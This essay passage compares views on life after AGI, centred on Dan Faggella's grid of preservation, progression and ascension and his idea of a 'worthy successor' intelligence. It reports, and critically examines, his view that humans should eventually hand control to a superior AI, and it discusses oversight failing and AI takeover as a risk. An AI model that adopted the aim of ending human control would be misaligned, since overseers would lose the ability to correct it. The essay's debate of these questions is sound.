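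Hassabis is as hopeful as Ibaraki but does not treat AGI as a spectrum. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that AGI, if it goes well, should bring "an era of maximum human flourishing", with people travelling to the stars. But he told a World Economic Forum podcast that what follows AGI is "uncharted territory". That uncertainty supports caution more than confidence in any particular outcome, including abundance.

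### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella sees a richer humanity as at most an intermediate stage. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he explains to Koetsier a grid he uses to compare people's hopes for AI. One axis has three destinations. "Preservation" means never building anything much beyond humanity, "progression" means using strong AI and enhanced brains while keeping human identity and values at the centre, and "ascension" means hoping that intelligence will go as far beyond us as we have gone beyond our distant ancestors. The other axis has three ways of getting there: strict control, collaboration through treaties and bodies such as the UN, and complete openness.

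Faggella places himself at collaboration and ascension. He reasons that life began with something like "wiggling amino acids", and that people now experience far more richness than such things could. He presumes there is as much room above us as below. If so, a future that stopped at humanity would give up most of the value that could exist, and the "great moral good" would be for intelligence to keep growing. But he does not expect this to happen by itself. The first strong AI built in a race might have nothing worth passing on, so he wants coordination and forethought before anyone builds it.

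There are good reasons to put this question at the centre of governance. If developers build minds far beyond ours, human supervision may not last, because people can't usefully check decisions they can't follow. The first such system might also shape everything that comes after it, which would make a bad choice permanent. Rules that deal only with keeping people in charge would then leave the most important decision to whichever company finished first. Faggella told Koetsier that most of the business leaders he meets avoid the subject, in part because they prefer to picture their children enjoying the family lake house in 20 years.

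The word "presumably" marks a weak point in his argument. Greater intelligence may not bring richer experience, and a brilliant machine might feel nothing at all. Replacing humanity with such a machine would destroy value, and no accepted test could detect the problem beforehand. Faggella insists that a successor be worthy in order to exclude such outcomes, but doing so in practice would require knowledge of machine minds that nobody has. He discussed "succession scenarios to avoid" with the writer Robert Wright in January 2026, according to NonZero Newsletter (2026).

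The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy rejects the goal itself. According to Faggella, Yampolskiy thinks that posthuman value doesn't count and that what matters continues through his children and his own consciousness. Someone who doesn't go that far could still object that people alive today have not agreed to a successor, however admirable it might be.

No published source shows Ibaraki discussing the idea of a worthy successor. Faggella had discussed it in Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), seven months before he interviewed Ibaraki. The first governance episode, The Trajectory's *Keeping a Pulse on AGI's Takeoff*, introduced the series as a search for posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future. By Ibaraki's episode, the description had changed to the aims and workings of governance, and none of the four standard questions mentions a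 successor, as the notes to The Trajectory's *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination* (2024) show. Faggella also runs a separate Worthy Successor series, which reached its twenty-first episode with The Trajectory's *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence*. Still, his question about what governance should attempt to do left Ibaraki free to raise the subject.

Ibaraki's other statements would put him at collaboration and progression on Faggella's grid. He wants brain-machine interfaces, longer healthy lives and AI that works on human problems, with people making the decisions. Faggella puts Yoshua Bengio in the same square, though he adds that Bengio is open to a gradual ascension later. Faggella also thinks it may make sense for the world to stay there "for a little while", so he and Ibaraki could support many of the same measures over the next few years, though for different purposes.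 Ibaraki lists an AI takeover among the risks and treats human oversight as a permanent minimum, while Faggella would eventually want people to give up control, provided that what replaced them deserved it.
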